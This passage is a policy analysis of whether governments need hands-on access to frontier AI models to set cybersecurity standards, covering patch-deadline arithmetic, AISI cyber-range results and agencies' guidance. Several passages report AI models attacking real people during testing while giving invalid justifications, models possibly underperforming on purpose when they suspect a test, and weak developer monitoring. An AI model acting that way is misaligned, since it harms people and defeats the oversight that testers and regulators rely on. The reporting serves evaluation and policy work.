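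"The model must not help an unvetted user write a working exploit" would be a performance-based rule. A government could write this rule without access to the model, but someone would need access to check whether the developer has complied. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* argues that performance-based rules in general work only if regulators can measure performance. Since no model refuses every harmful request, the rule must also specify how often the model has to refuse, and setting a realistic rate takes some knowledge of what safeguards can achieve.

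Another option is management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. The EU's code of practice works partly like this. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) warn in *Management-Based Regulation* that regulators must be much more closely involved with companies under this approach than under other kinds of rule, partly because it is unclear what counts as good management. A regulator who has never tested a comparable model would struggle to tell a careful assessment from a complacent one.

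Under both approaches, governments don't need access until they enforce the standard. Schuett and colleagues accept this, and pair their broad principles with close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. Without that oversight, broad principles would leave the decisions to companies whose incentives, they say, do not match the public interest. Standards for defenders have less of this problem, because an auditor can check from an agency's own records whether it installed an update within three days.

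### What is the knowledge worth?

Economists and health researchers have a method for deciding whether information is worth collecting. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the expected value of information as the expected benefit of knowing the uncertain quantities better, such as a lower chance of a wrong decision. The expected value of perfect information is the expected benefit of removing all the uncertainty, which is the most any real test can be worth.

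A patch deadline is a simple example, using invented numbers. An agency has to choose between a 14-day and a 3-day deadline for fixing a serious flaw. Let D be the deadline and T the time until an exploit arrives, both in days. If everyone patches on the last permitted day, systems are open to attack for D − T days if the exploit arrives before the deadline, and zero days otherwise. Each of those days causes 1 unit of harm. The 3-day rule also causes 6 more units of harm than the 14-day rule through disruption, such as overtime and updates that break something.

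If T is 10, the 14-day rule leaves four exposed days, for a total loss of 4, while the 3-day rule leaves none but causes a loss of 6 through disruption. If T is 1, the 14-day rule leaves 13 exposed days, for a total loss of 13, while the 3-day rule leaves two, for a total of 8 with the disruption included.

| Time to exploit | Cost of 14-day rule | Cost of 3-day rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
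| T = 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 days |
| T = 1 | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 8.5 | 7 | 3 days |

A writer who thinks both values of T equally likely picks 3 days, with an expected loss of 7 units. Finding out T before choosing would lower the expected loss to 6, the average of 4 and 8, so knowing T is worth 1 unit.

If the 3-day rule causes only 1 unit more disruption than the 14-day rule, its total harm is 1 unit against 4 when T is 10, and 3 against 13 when T is 1. The agency should choose the 3-day rule either way, so knowing T would not help. Access to the model is valuable to a standard-writer when it could change the choice. Here, that requires the extra disruption to be between 4 and 11 units. Below 4 the 3-day rule is always better, and above 11 the 14-day rule is.

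Precise knowledge is often unnecessary too. With disruption set at its original value of 6, the 3-day rule is better whenever T is under 8 days, so an agency choosing between these two rules would not need to know whether a model takes an hour or a day to write an exploit. Anthropic's published results would be enough for the agency to decide, if it believed them and thought attackers would soon have similar tools.

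### Where the example is too simple

In reality, T varies from flaw to flaw. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of the 18 Firefox flaws and failed on the other ten. Suppose that T is 1 for those eight, that nobody ever exploits the rest, and that the invented costs apply to each flaw. The 14-day rule would then cost an average of about 5.8 units per flaw and the 3-day rule about 6.9, so the longer deadline would be better even though some exploits arrive within a day. A rule that set the 3-day deadline for only those eight flaws and the 14-day deadline for the rest would cost about 3.6. Knowing which flaws a model can exploit may therefore be worth more than knowing how fast it works. But an agency would have to learn this again for every batch of patches, so it would need continuing access to a model or to someone else's results.

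T can also be negative. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. For Firefox, the fix typically appeared in the public source code 19 days before the update that contained it, so Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix. A deadline for users cannot shorten that delay. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shortened it by releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

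Published figures for T vary widely, even for the same year. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites a median of 840 days for that year from the security company Checkmarx. The two presumably counted different flaws or started measuring at different points. A writer who used either number without checking could badly misjudge T.

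Attackers may also lack the model that the agency tested. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards turned off. An agency that based its deadline on Mythos Preview would have been too cautious for that month's attackers. But standards stay in force for years, and a deadline should suit the models that attackers will have during that time. Early access helps the agency see what those models could do, but it must still guess how soon similar abilities will spread.

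A capability test measures T only indirectly and can underestimate or overestimate it. Xiao and colleagues attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Their Windows exploits started from an account on the machine, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Real attackers also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. These omissions make T look shorter than it is. A limited budget makes it look longer, which is why *Aftershock* treats its 17 exploits as a minimum.

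An unreliable test is worth less than perfect knowledge, and may be worth nothing. Suppose a test in the invented example gives the right value of T 80% of the time. The agency would follow the result, and its expected loss would fall from 7 to 6.7, so the test would be worth 0.3 units, compared with 1 for perfect knowledge. If the test were right only 70% of the time, the agency should choose the 3-day rule whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

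Waiting for a test also causes losses. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for regulators of toxic chemicals and found that the timing of a test strongly affected its value, and that a quick test could be worth having even if it left more uncertainty. An agency that keeps a 14-day rule while it negotiates for access incurs an expected loss of 8.5 units per flaw. Switching to 3 days at once would reduce that to 7. Unless changing a rule itself causes large losses, the agency should adopt the best rule it can now and revise it when results arrive.

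Attackers can also respond to the rule itself. If defenders always patch one class of flaw within three days, attackers have reason to put more work into the others. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers who choose which flaws to develop exploits for, and argues that comparing patching rules by replaying past attacks can rank them wrongly. The paper uses synthetic data, so it cannot show how large the effect is in practice.

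Finally, the example assumes that everyone meets the deadline. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that even critical systems can go months or years without an available fix. If an organisation takes 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's figures, cutting its official deadline from 14 days to 3 has no effect on its exposure unless it also patches faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation and found that most of the delay came from installing patches, and that writing them faster made little difference.

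The amount of disruption that patching causes is just as uncertain. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) explains that a patch is most likely to cause problems when it first comes out, before other users have discovered its faults, so a short deadline makes administrators install updates at the riskiest time. AI is also adding to their workload. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. An agency can estimate the disruption by asking administrators how long updates take and how often they go wrong. In the example, this could be enough to choose the deadline without any access to the model.

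## What does hands-on testing show that published claims do not?

An agency that waits for test results before writing a rule needs those tests to measure what attackers could really do. AISI, the British testing body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It has published many of its results, including some for Mythos Preview while it was unavailable to the public. These results illustrate what a government can learn by running a model itself, and how such tests can mislead.

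### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks. A tester hides a string of text, the "flag", inside a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. A task might involve attacking a website or reverse engineering a program, which means working out what it does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It gives each model several attempts at each task, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. It also limits how much text the model may read and write. For the two harder levels, the limit was 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

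According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and could never retry, it would complete 32 steps in a row only about 19% of the time. In practice models can recover from some mistakes, so testers have to let the model attempt a long attack to learn its success rate, because they can't calculate it from the success rates of the parts.

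A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attack one machine after another. Ranges built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) start just after the attacker has got into the network. In "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network, the model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had done this before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

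Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial controls. Overall, AISI cautiously concluded that the model could attack at least a small, weakly defended business on its own once someone had given it access to the network.

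Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but the difference from Mythos Preview's three is too small to show which model is better. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison because it also counts progress in failed attempts. A chart published by The Decoder shows both models averaging around 22 steps.

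The success rate of a single attempt can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert defenders.

### Results since April

AISI's April results went out of date within weeks. Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, the version AISI tested first was an early internal one, and Project Glasswing's members received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore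 seem to have understated the capabilities of the model that companies were already using. Any agency with early access runs this risk, since a developer may keep improving a model while outsiders test it.

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is growing. For each of its narrower tasks, it records how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

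The trend does not depend on any one model, since leaving out a single earlier model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Published results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar 4.2 months. But AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. After that, the test could show that the model exceeded the range it could measure, but not by how much. AISI does not treat the curve as a forecast, and people writing standards should not either.

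AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for models to find, so a model had to find a way through that nobody had planned. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

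The table shows how often each model completed AISI's ranges.

| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in AISI's first report, 3 of 10 in its next |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
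| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones doubled, but that could still be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. But luck can't plausibly explain the jump on Zero Energy from no successes to success in every finished run. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC, which had helped with the design, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

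AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so at least one American developer was again giving the institute early access after the White House's request in September. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on three other new ranges as Mythos 5 had, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

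### How the companies' claims held up

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI checked the two claims separately, using only public evidence, and found much better support for the claim about exploiting flaws.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because some testers used the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

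The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws 21 notable organisations had on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is only one project, but it suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could have found.

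Testers can separate a model's skill from the money spent on it by running old and new models on the same software with the same budget, but outsiders can't do this without access to the new model. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 on its own tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. This suggests a real improvement in finding flaws, at least on the kinds of systems XBOW tests.

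XBOW also found weaknesses that would be easy to miss in an announcement. Mythos Preview was mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run. Losing access to a running copy of the system hurt its results more than losing the source code. Giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. This last finding may be the most useful to an agency without Mythos Preview, because it suggests that a cheaper model with a larger budget could show much of the same danger.

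OpenAI's claims for its Astra models have also held up fairly well. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench and two zero-days that the model had discovered on its own. AISI said its Zero Energy results support the view that both Astra models are at the Critical level.

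ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. It is public, so different testers can run the same test. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it to compare an earlier Moonshot model with others. But all 41 flaws in the benchmark are in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's browser, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model would do against a hospital's file server.

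In both cases, outside tests broadly supported the developer's claims, and anyone who dismissed the announcements as marketing was mostly wrong. But two cases are too few to justify accepting the next announcement without testing. The tests also provided information that the announcements lacked, such as failure rates and comparisons with competitors' models.

An agency can also use a model to check its own systems. AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. The models helped staff find several real problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI could not have learned about that setting from a developer's report. Other agencies could run a similar exercise with models already on general release.

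### How depth of access changes the answer

Two agencies with early access to the same model can learn very different things from it, depending on the kind of access they have. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine and change the model's internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that black-box testing alone can miss serious problems and gives little idea of what causes the ones it finds. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, documentation and the developer's own test results.

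The results of cybersecurity tests depend first on whether the model's safeguards are on. An agency that uses a model like any other customer measures what an ordinary user could get from it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that tested only the public version of Astra might therefore greatly underestimate the model's hacking ability. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the safeguards off, so its results don't show how hard it would be for a criminal to get the same help from the public version.

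The test results an agency needs depend on the standard it is writing. To set a patch deadline, it needs results with the model's safeguards off, because attackers may later get a similar model without them. A rule on jailbreak resistance requires results with the safeguards on, and judging how much harm the safeguards prevent requires both.

Some testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This helped AISI investigate the July 2026 tests in which models acted against real people, a downside of testing that Muncaster (2026) describes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation to find out why this happened. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications.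 It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

The investigators learned of the model's excuses for the attacks only by reading its reasoning. But the excuses poorly predicted what the model would say when asked, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. An agency that can read a model's reasoning should use it for clues and check it against what the model does.

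If testers are allowed to train the model further, a short course of training on hacking tasks may bring out abilities that their instructions did not, or stop the model from refusing. With the full weights (the numbers that make up the model), testers can also study its internal activity and use more powerful methods to search for jailbreaks. This gives them roughly the same access as a thief who has stolen the model, or anyone who downloads an open-weight one. A government that writes rules on protecting models from theft has good reason to want this access. One that sets a patch deadline can probably manage without it, as long as it can run the model with the safeguards off and a generous budget.

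Deeper access is harder to arrange because sharing a model's weights creates another place they could be stolen from. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could use technical, physical and legal protections to let auditors work on a model without giving them a copy.

Access to a developer's private documents can matter as much as access to the model itself. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's judgment that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report convinced METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

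METR's review was about misalignment, not cyber defence, so it can't show that Anthropic's cyber reports have similar omissions. It does show that a careful reader of public material can overestimate a developer's protections. This matters most for standards for developers, because a government judging whether a company's monitoring is good enough would want to see the examples METR saw.

### How far to trust the tests

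AISI's early ranges were easier than many real networks. They lacked security staff fighting back and defensive software that companies often use, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy's stronger controls address part of this objection, but a range can't show how often criminals will carry out such attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. This is a good reason not to treat a range result as a prediction, though it does not prove the tests wrong, because attackers may not yet have had models as good as the ones AISI tested.

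A model's score also depends on its token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI sets a much lower limit for its time horizons, because without one the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The low limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. A standard-writer should ask how much an attacker could afford to spend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would hardly deter even a small criminal group.

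Testers often have little time as well. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Each run takes about 15 hours, so only about six fit into four days one after another. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but they have few chances to study the results, improve their tools and instructions, and try again. A model that fails in such a short period might succeed with better preparation, though this is not a concern when a model succeeds on every run, as on Zero Energy.

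The same model can do very well on one test and badly on another. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every finished run, but it solved none of the "Elite" challenges set by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, so it did slightly better on challenges that were rated harder. People's ratings of difficulty don't seem to match what is difficult for a model. This is a problem for developer standards in particular, because a rule that applied only to models able to solve "hard" tasks might set an arbitrary threshold.

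A benchmark score can also mislead when some of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym, another benchmark, contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of exploit it asks for. A model that exploited 40% of the flaws would have achieved about 60% of what was possible. A government might write a threshold into law, such as 70%, that no model could ever reach.

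A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. If it thinks nobody can get hurt, it may attack more readily than it would elsewhere, and so look more reckless than it is. Testers could use this to explain away bad behaviour, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. A model could also hold back during a test and look less capable than it is. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, although a single success shows that it can.

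A more basic limitation for anyone setting a patch deadline is that AISI's ranges start after the attacker has got in, so they don't measure the time to exploit. Anthropic's own experiments with Firefox and Windows patches came much closer to measuring it, so on this question the developer published more useful figures than the government testers. The range results are more relevant to rules about detecting intruders. If a model can take over a fairly secure network in about 15 hours, a company that checks its alerts once a week will usually find out too late.

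## What did agencies with and without access write?

If results like AISI's matter much to people who write rules, agencies that had them should have written different rules from agencies that did not. Events between April and June 2026 provide a rough natural experiment. Agencies in several countries wrote about the same new threat, some with results from government tests of Mythos Preview and others with only news reports and published accounts.

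Some agencies are hard to classify as having or lacking access. British ministers had AISI's results when they wrote to businesses in April. The UK's NCSC works closely with AISI and probably had them too, though it is unclear whether its own staff had run the model by May. CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One, too late to use the model in drafting its patching directive, so it counts as an agency without access. There is no sign that New Zealand's cyber agency had the model.

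| Document | Date in 2026 | Issuer's access to Mythos Preview | Binding? | Main content | Evidence of what AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministers' open letter | 15 April | Yes, through AISI | No | Board attention, basic certification, NCSC services | AISI's results |
| New Zealand's first guidance | 23 April | None known | No | Questions for leaders, basic protections | Anthropic's claims |
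| Ofcom's letter to essential services | Late April | None known | No, but it comes from a regulator | Follow the NCSC's advice | AISI's published results |
| UK NCSC's "patch wave" warning | 1 May | Probably AISI's results | No | Prepare for a surge of updates | General statements |
| CISA's directive BOD 26-04 | 10 June | None during drafting | Yes, for federal civilian agencies | Deadlines of 3, 14 and 60 days | AI "may" shorten the time to react |
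| New Zealand's second guidance | 18 June | None known | No | Assume a break-in, reduce exposure | Industry reports |

CISA's guidance was more exact than the British ministers', even though the ministers had test results and CISA had no hands-on experience. CISA set deadlines measured in days, while the ministers gave general advice.

### The British letter and the "patch wave"

Kendall and Jarvis opened their letter by saying that the most serious attacks had always depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were now becoming able to do that work. AISI's tests supported this. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the institute had found Mythos Preview substantially more capable at attacking systems than any model it had tested before.

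The test results gave the ministers a reason to write, but their advice was familiar and none of it was a response to Mythos. They asked boards to use the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, and businesses to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a scheme that covers the most common attacks. They also recommended the NCSC's guidance and its free Early Warning service.

That was probably right for most of the letter's readers. Many businesses lack the basic protections, and most intrusions still exploit that. But a company that already had all of them would have learned only that the danger was growing, not how quickly to install updates or which of its existing defences might stop working.

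A week later Black passed the message on to operators of essential services. Black's letter for Ofcom says AISI found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than any earlier one, while techUK's summary used the word "substantially". Either word is defensible, since Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 16 for the next best model. But operators who read different summaries could have formed quite different ideas of the threat. Anyone basing a standard on AISI's work should use its numbers rather than these summaries.

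The NCSC's warning of 1 May was more specific about what would happen next. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected a "patch wave", a rush of software updates that organisations would have to install across all their systems. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that he also saw a growing risk of attackers exploiting flaws on a large scale. The underlying cause was technical debt, the backlog of weaknesses that builds up when companies put off fixing their software. Computer Weekly quotes Whitehouse as predicting that AI would cause a "forced correction" of this debt in all types of software, both open source and commercial.

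The NCSC recommended automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software, and a policy of installing updates by default, according to SQ Magazine. Two and a half weeks later, Whitehouse explained the limits of this advice in an interview for Gray (2026), *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. Faster patching offers limited protection when AI is speeding up the discovery of zero-days, because organisations can't install a fix until one exists. They therefore also need to connect fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better.

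The forecast was good. Microsoft released a record number of fixes in July, so organisations that had followed the advice had two months to prepare. But the NCSC may not have needed AISI's results to make the forecast. Anyone who believed Anthropic's April announcement of thousands of flaws, most of them unpatched, could have predicted a flood of updates.

### What CISA's directive requires

Before June, federal agencies had two sets of patching deadlines. According to Automox, which sells patching software, they had 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-connected systems and about two weeks to fix anything on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the KEV catalog. Agencies had to treat every flaw on the list as equally urgent. BOD 26-04 replaced this system with four questions.

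An agency must first determine whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network. If it can't tell, it must assume that they can. CISA answers the other three questions, which are whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate its use, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a technical guide to the directive, defines automation as being able to reliably automate four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. Total control includes being able to read everything on the system.

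The answers can combine in 16 ways, and the directive gives a deadline for each. They reduce to the following rules.

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Known exploited flaws that give total control and are either exposed or automatable |
| 3 days | Other flaws that are exposed and automatable, if they are known exploited or give total control |
| 14 days | All other known exploited flaws, and exposed flaws that are either automatable or give total control |
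| 60 days | Other flaws that are exposed or automatable |
| Next major system upgrade | Flaws that are not known exploited, exposed or automatable |

The three-day deadline applies to any flaw with at least three of the four risk factors, as The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* also reports. Some early coverage mentioned only flaws with all four, which makes the rule sound much narrower than it is.

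Agencies can often get more time to fix a flaw by disconnecting the machine from the internet. If the flaw is automatable and gives total control, but isn't known to have been exploited, the deadline then moves from three days to 60. In CERT/CC's table, the worst flaws, which have all four risk factors, still have three after the machine is disconnected and still have to be fixed in three days, although Automox describes them as moving to a slower deadline.

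The directive required agencies to update their policies at once and revise their procedures within 60 days. The new deadlines apply from 7 December, by which time agencies must also have labelled every machine they own that outsiders can reach (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

### How much the directive depends on AI

CISA could answer most of its four questions without knowing anything about frontier models. A scan shows whether a machine is exposed, reports of attacks show whether criminals are using a flaw, and the technical details of the flaw usually show how much control it gives an attacker. In the directive itself, CISA wrote only that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have to react.

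Automation is the exception, because whether an attacker can automate an exploit depends on the attacker's tools, and a better model can turn a "no" into a "yes". That change shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible combinations of the other three answers. For example, the deadline for a known exploited flaw that gives partial control of an exposed machine would fall from 14 days to three.

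The lowest tier contains only flaws that attackers can't exploit automatically, so it would be empty if a model could automate the exploitation of every flaw. More than 60% of flaws at the large agency that CISA studied were in that tier, and all of them would then have a deadline of 60 days or less. CISA expects agencies to make time for urgent patches by postponing minor ones, so this part of its plan depends heavily on what models can do.

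The three-day deadline depends less on how quickly AI can write exploits than the publicity suggests. Five of the 16 combinations have that deadline, and in four of them attackers are already using the flaw. An exploit already exists in those four cases, so how quickly a new model could have written one makes no difference. An agency's remaining risk depends on how soon attackers reach its own machines. AI may well speed that up, but CISA could also judge that speed from past attacks.

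The longer deadlines are harder to defend. Agencies have 14 days to fix a flaw that gives attackers total control of an exposed machine, provided that nobody is known to have exploited it and CISA does not think attackers can automate the attack. That deadline is reasonable if an exploit usually takes weeks to write, but Xiao and colleagues had just shown that Mythos Preview could write some browser exploits within hours. Browser flaws differ from flaws in government servers, and few attackers had a model that good in June. Still, early access would probably have been more useful for checking the 14-day deadline than the three-day one.

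The directive also shortens a deadline when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog, so an agency may have far less than 14 days. But CISA adds a flaw only after it learns that attackers have used it. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers are already using but CISA has not yet added to the catalog. That gap becomes more serious as exploits get quicker to write.

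FedRAMP's matching rules require cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. A standard-writer who has never used the model can write such a rule, because the company has to prove that a flaw is less dangerous. The rule creates extra work on flaws that turn out to be hard to exploit automatically. FedRAMP reduces this work by letting companies use temporary protections, such as taking the system off the internet, in place of a full fix.

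### Where the three days came from

Much of the directive is older than Mythos Preview. CISA's rules "strongly" match FedRAMP's, which were first proposed in August 2025. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that the security company VulnCheck has been rating flaws for automation and control since 2024, after CISA began publishing such ratings. He told CyberScoop that the directive follows the approach VulnCheck has taken with its customers for years.

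The three-day deadline was new, and CISA was considering it well before it had the model. In early May, a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were discussing the deadline because of models such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. CISA had usually given agencies three weeks to fix a flaw in the KEV catalog, and more recently about two.

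The May proposal was stricter than the final rule. It would have made three days the default for every flaw in the catalog, whereas the directive sets that deadline only when at least two more risk factors are present and allows 14 days otherwise. Experts had told Reuters that the proposal would be hard to carry out. Kecia Hoyt of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint said that three days was "simply impossible for some environments", because administrators have to test an update before they install it. Chris Butera, a senior official at CISA, said it had also discussed the new deadlines with several agencies before issuing them. Concerns about feasibility probably shaped the final version more than new information about AI did, though CISA has not explained the change.

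This history makes CISA an imperfect example of an agency without access. CISA did not have the model, but the NSA or CAISI could have told Cairncross or CISA what it had learned from the model. CISA may therefore have had better information than an agency in a country where no part of the government had access.

### New Zealand and Singapore

New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the NCSC, relied openly on the developer. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), it attributed to Anthropic the key claim that Mythos Preview could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. Singapore's April advisory was just as cautious.

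The New Zealand guidance said that frontier models other than Mythos Preview could find flaws, but that creating a working exploit was "not an automated process". This was roughly true of Anthropic's earlier models, but it soon went out of date when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in several tests. An agency with a testing programme would have noticed the change sooner.

The mistake did little harm because none of the advice depended on it. The agency told network defenders to divide their networks, remove unused software and accounts, and patch often, starting with systems exposed to the internet. It gave senior leaders questions to ask their security teams, including how the organisation would manage if it had to install updates more often, a concern much like the one in the British warning a week later.

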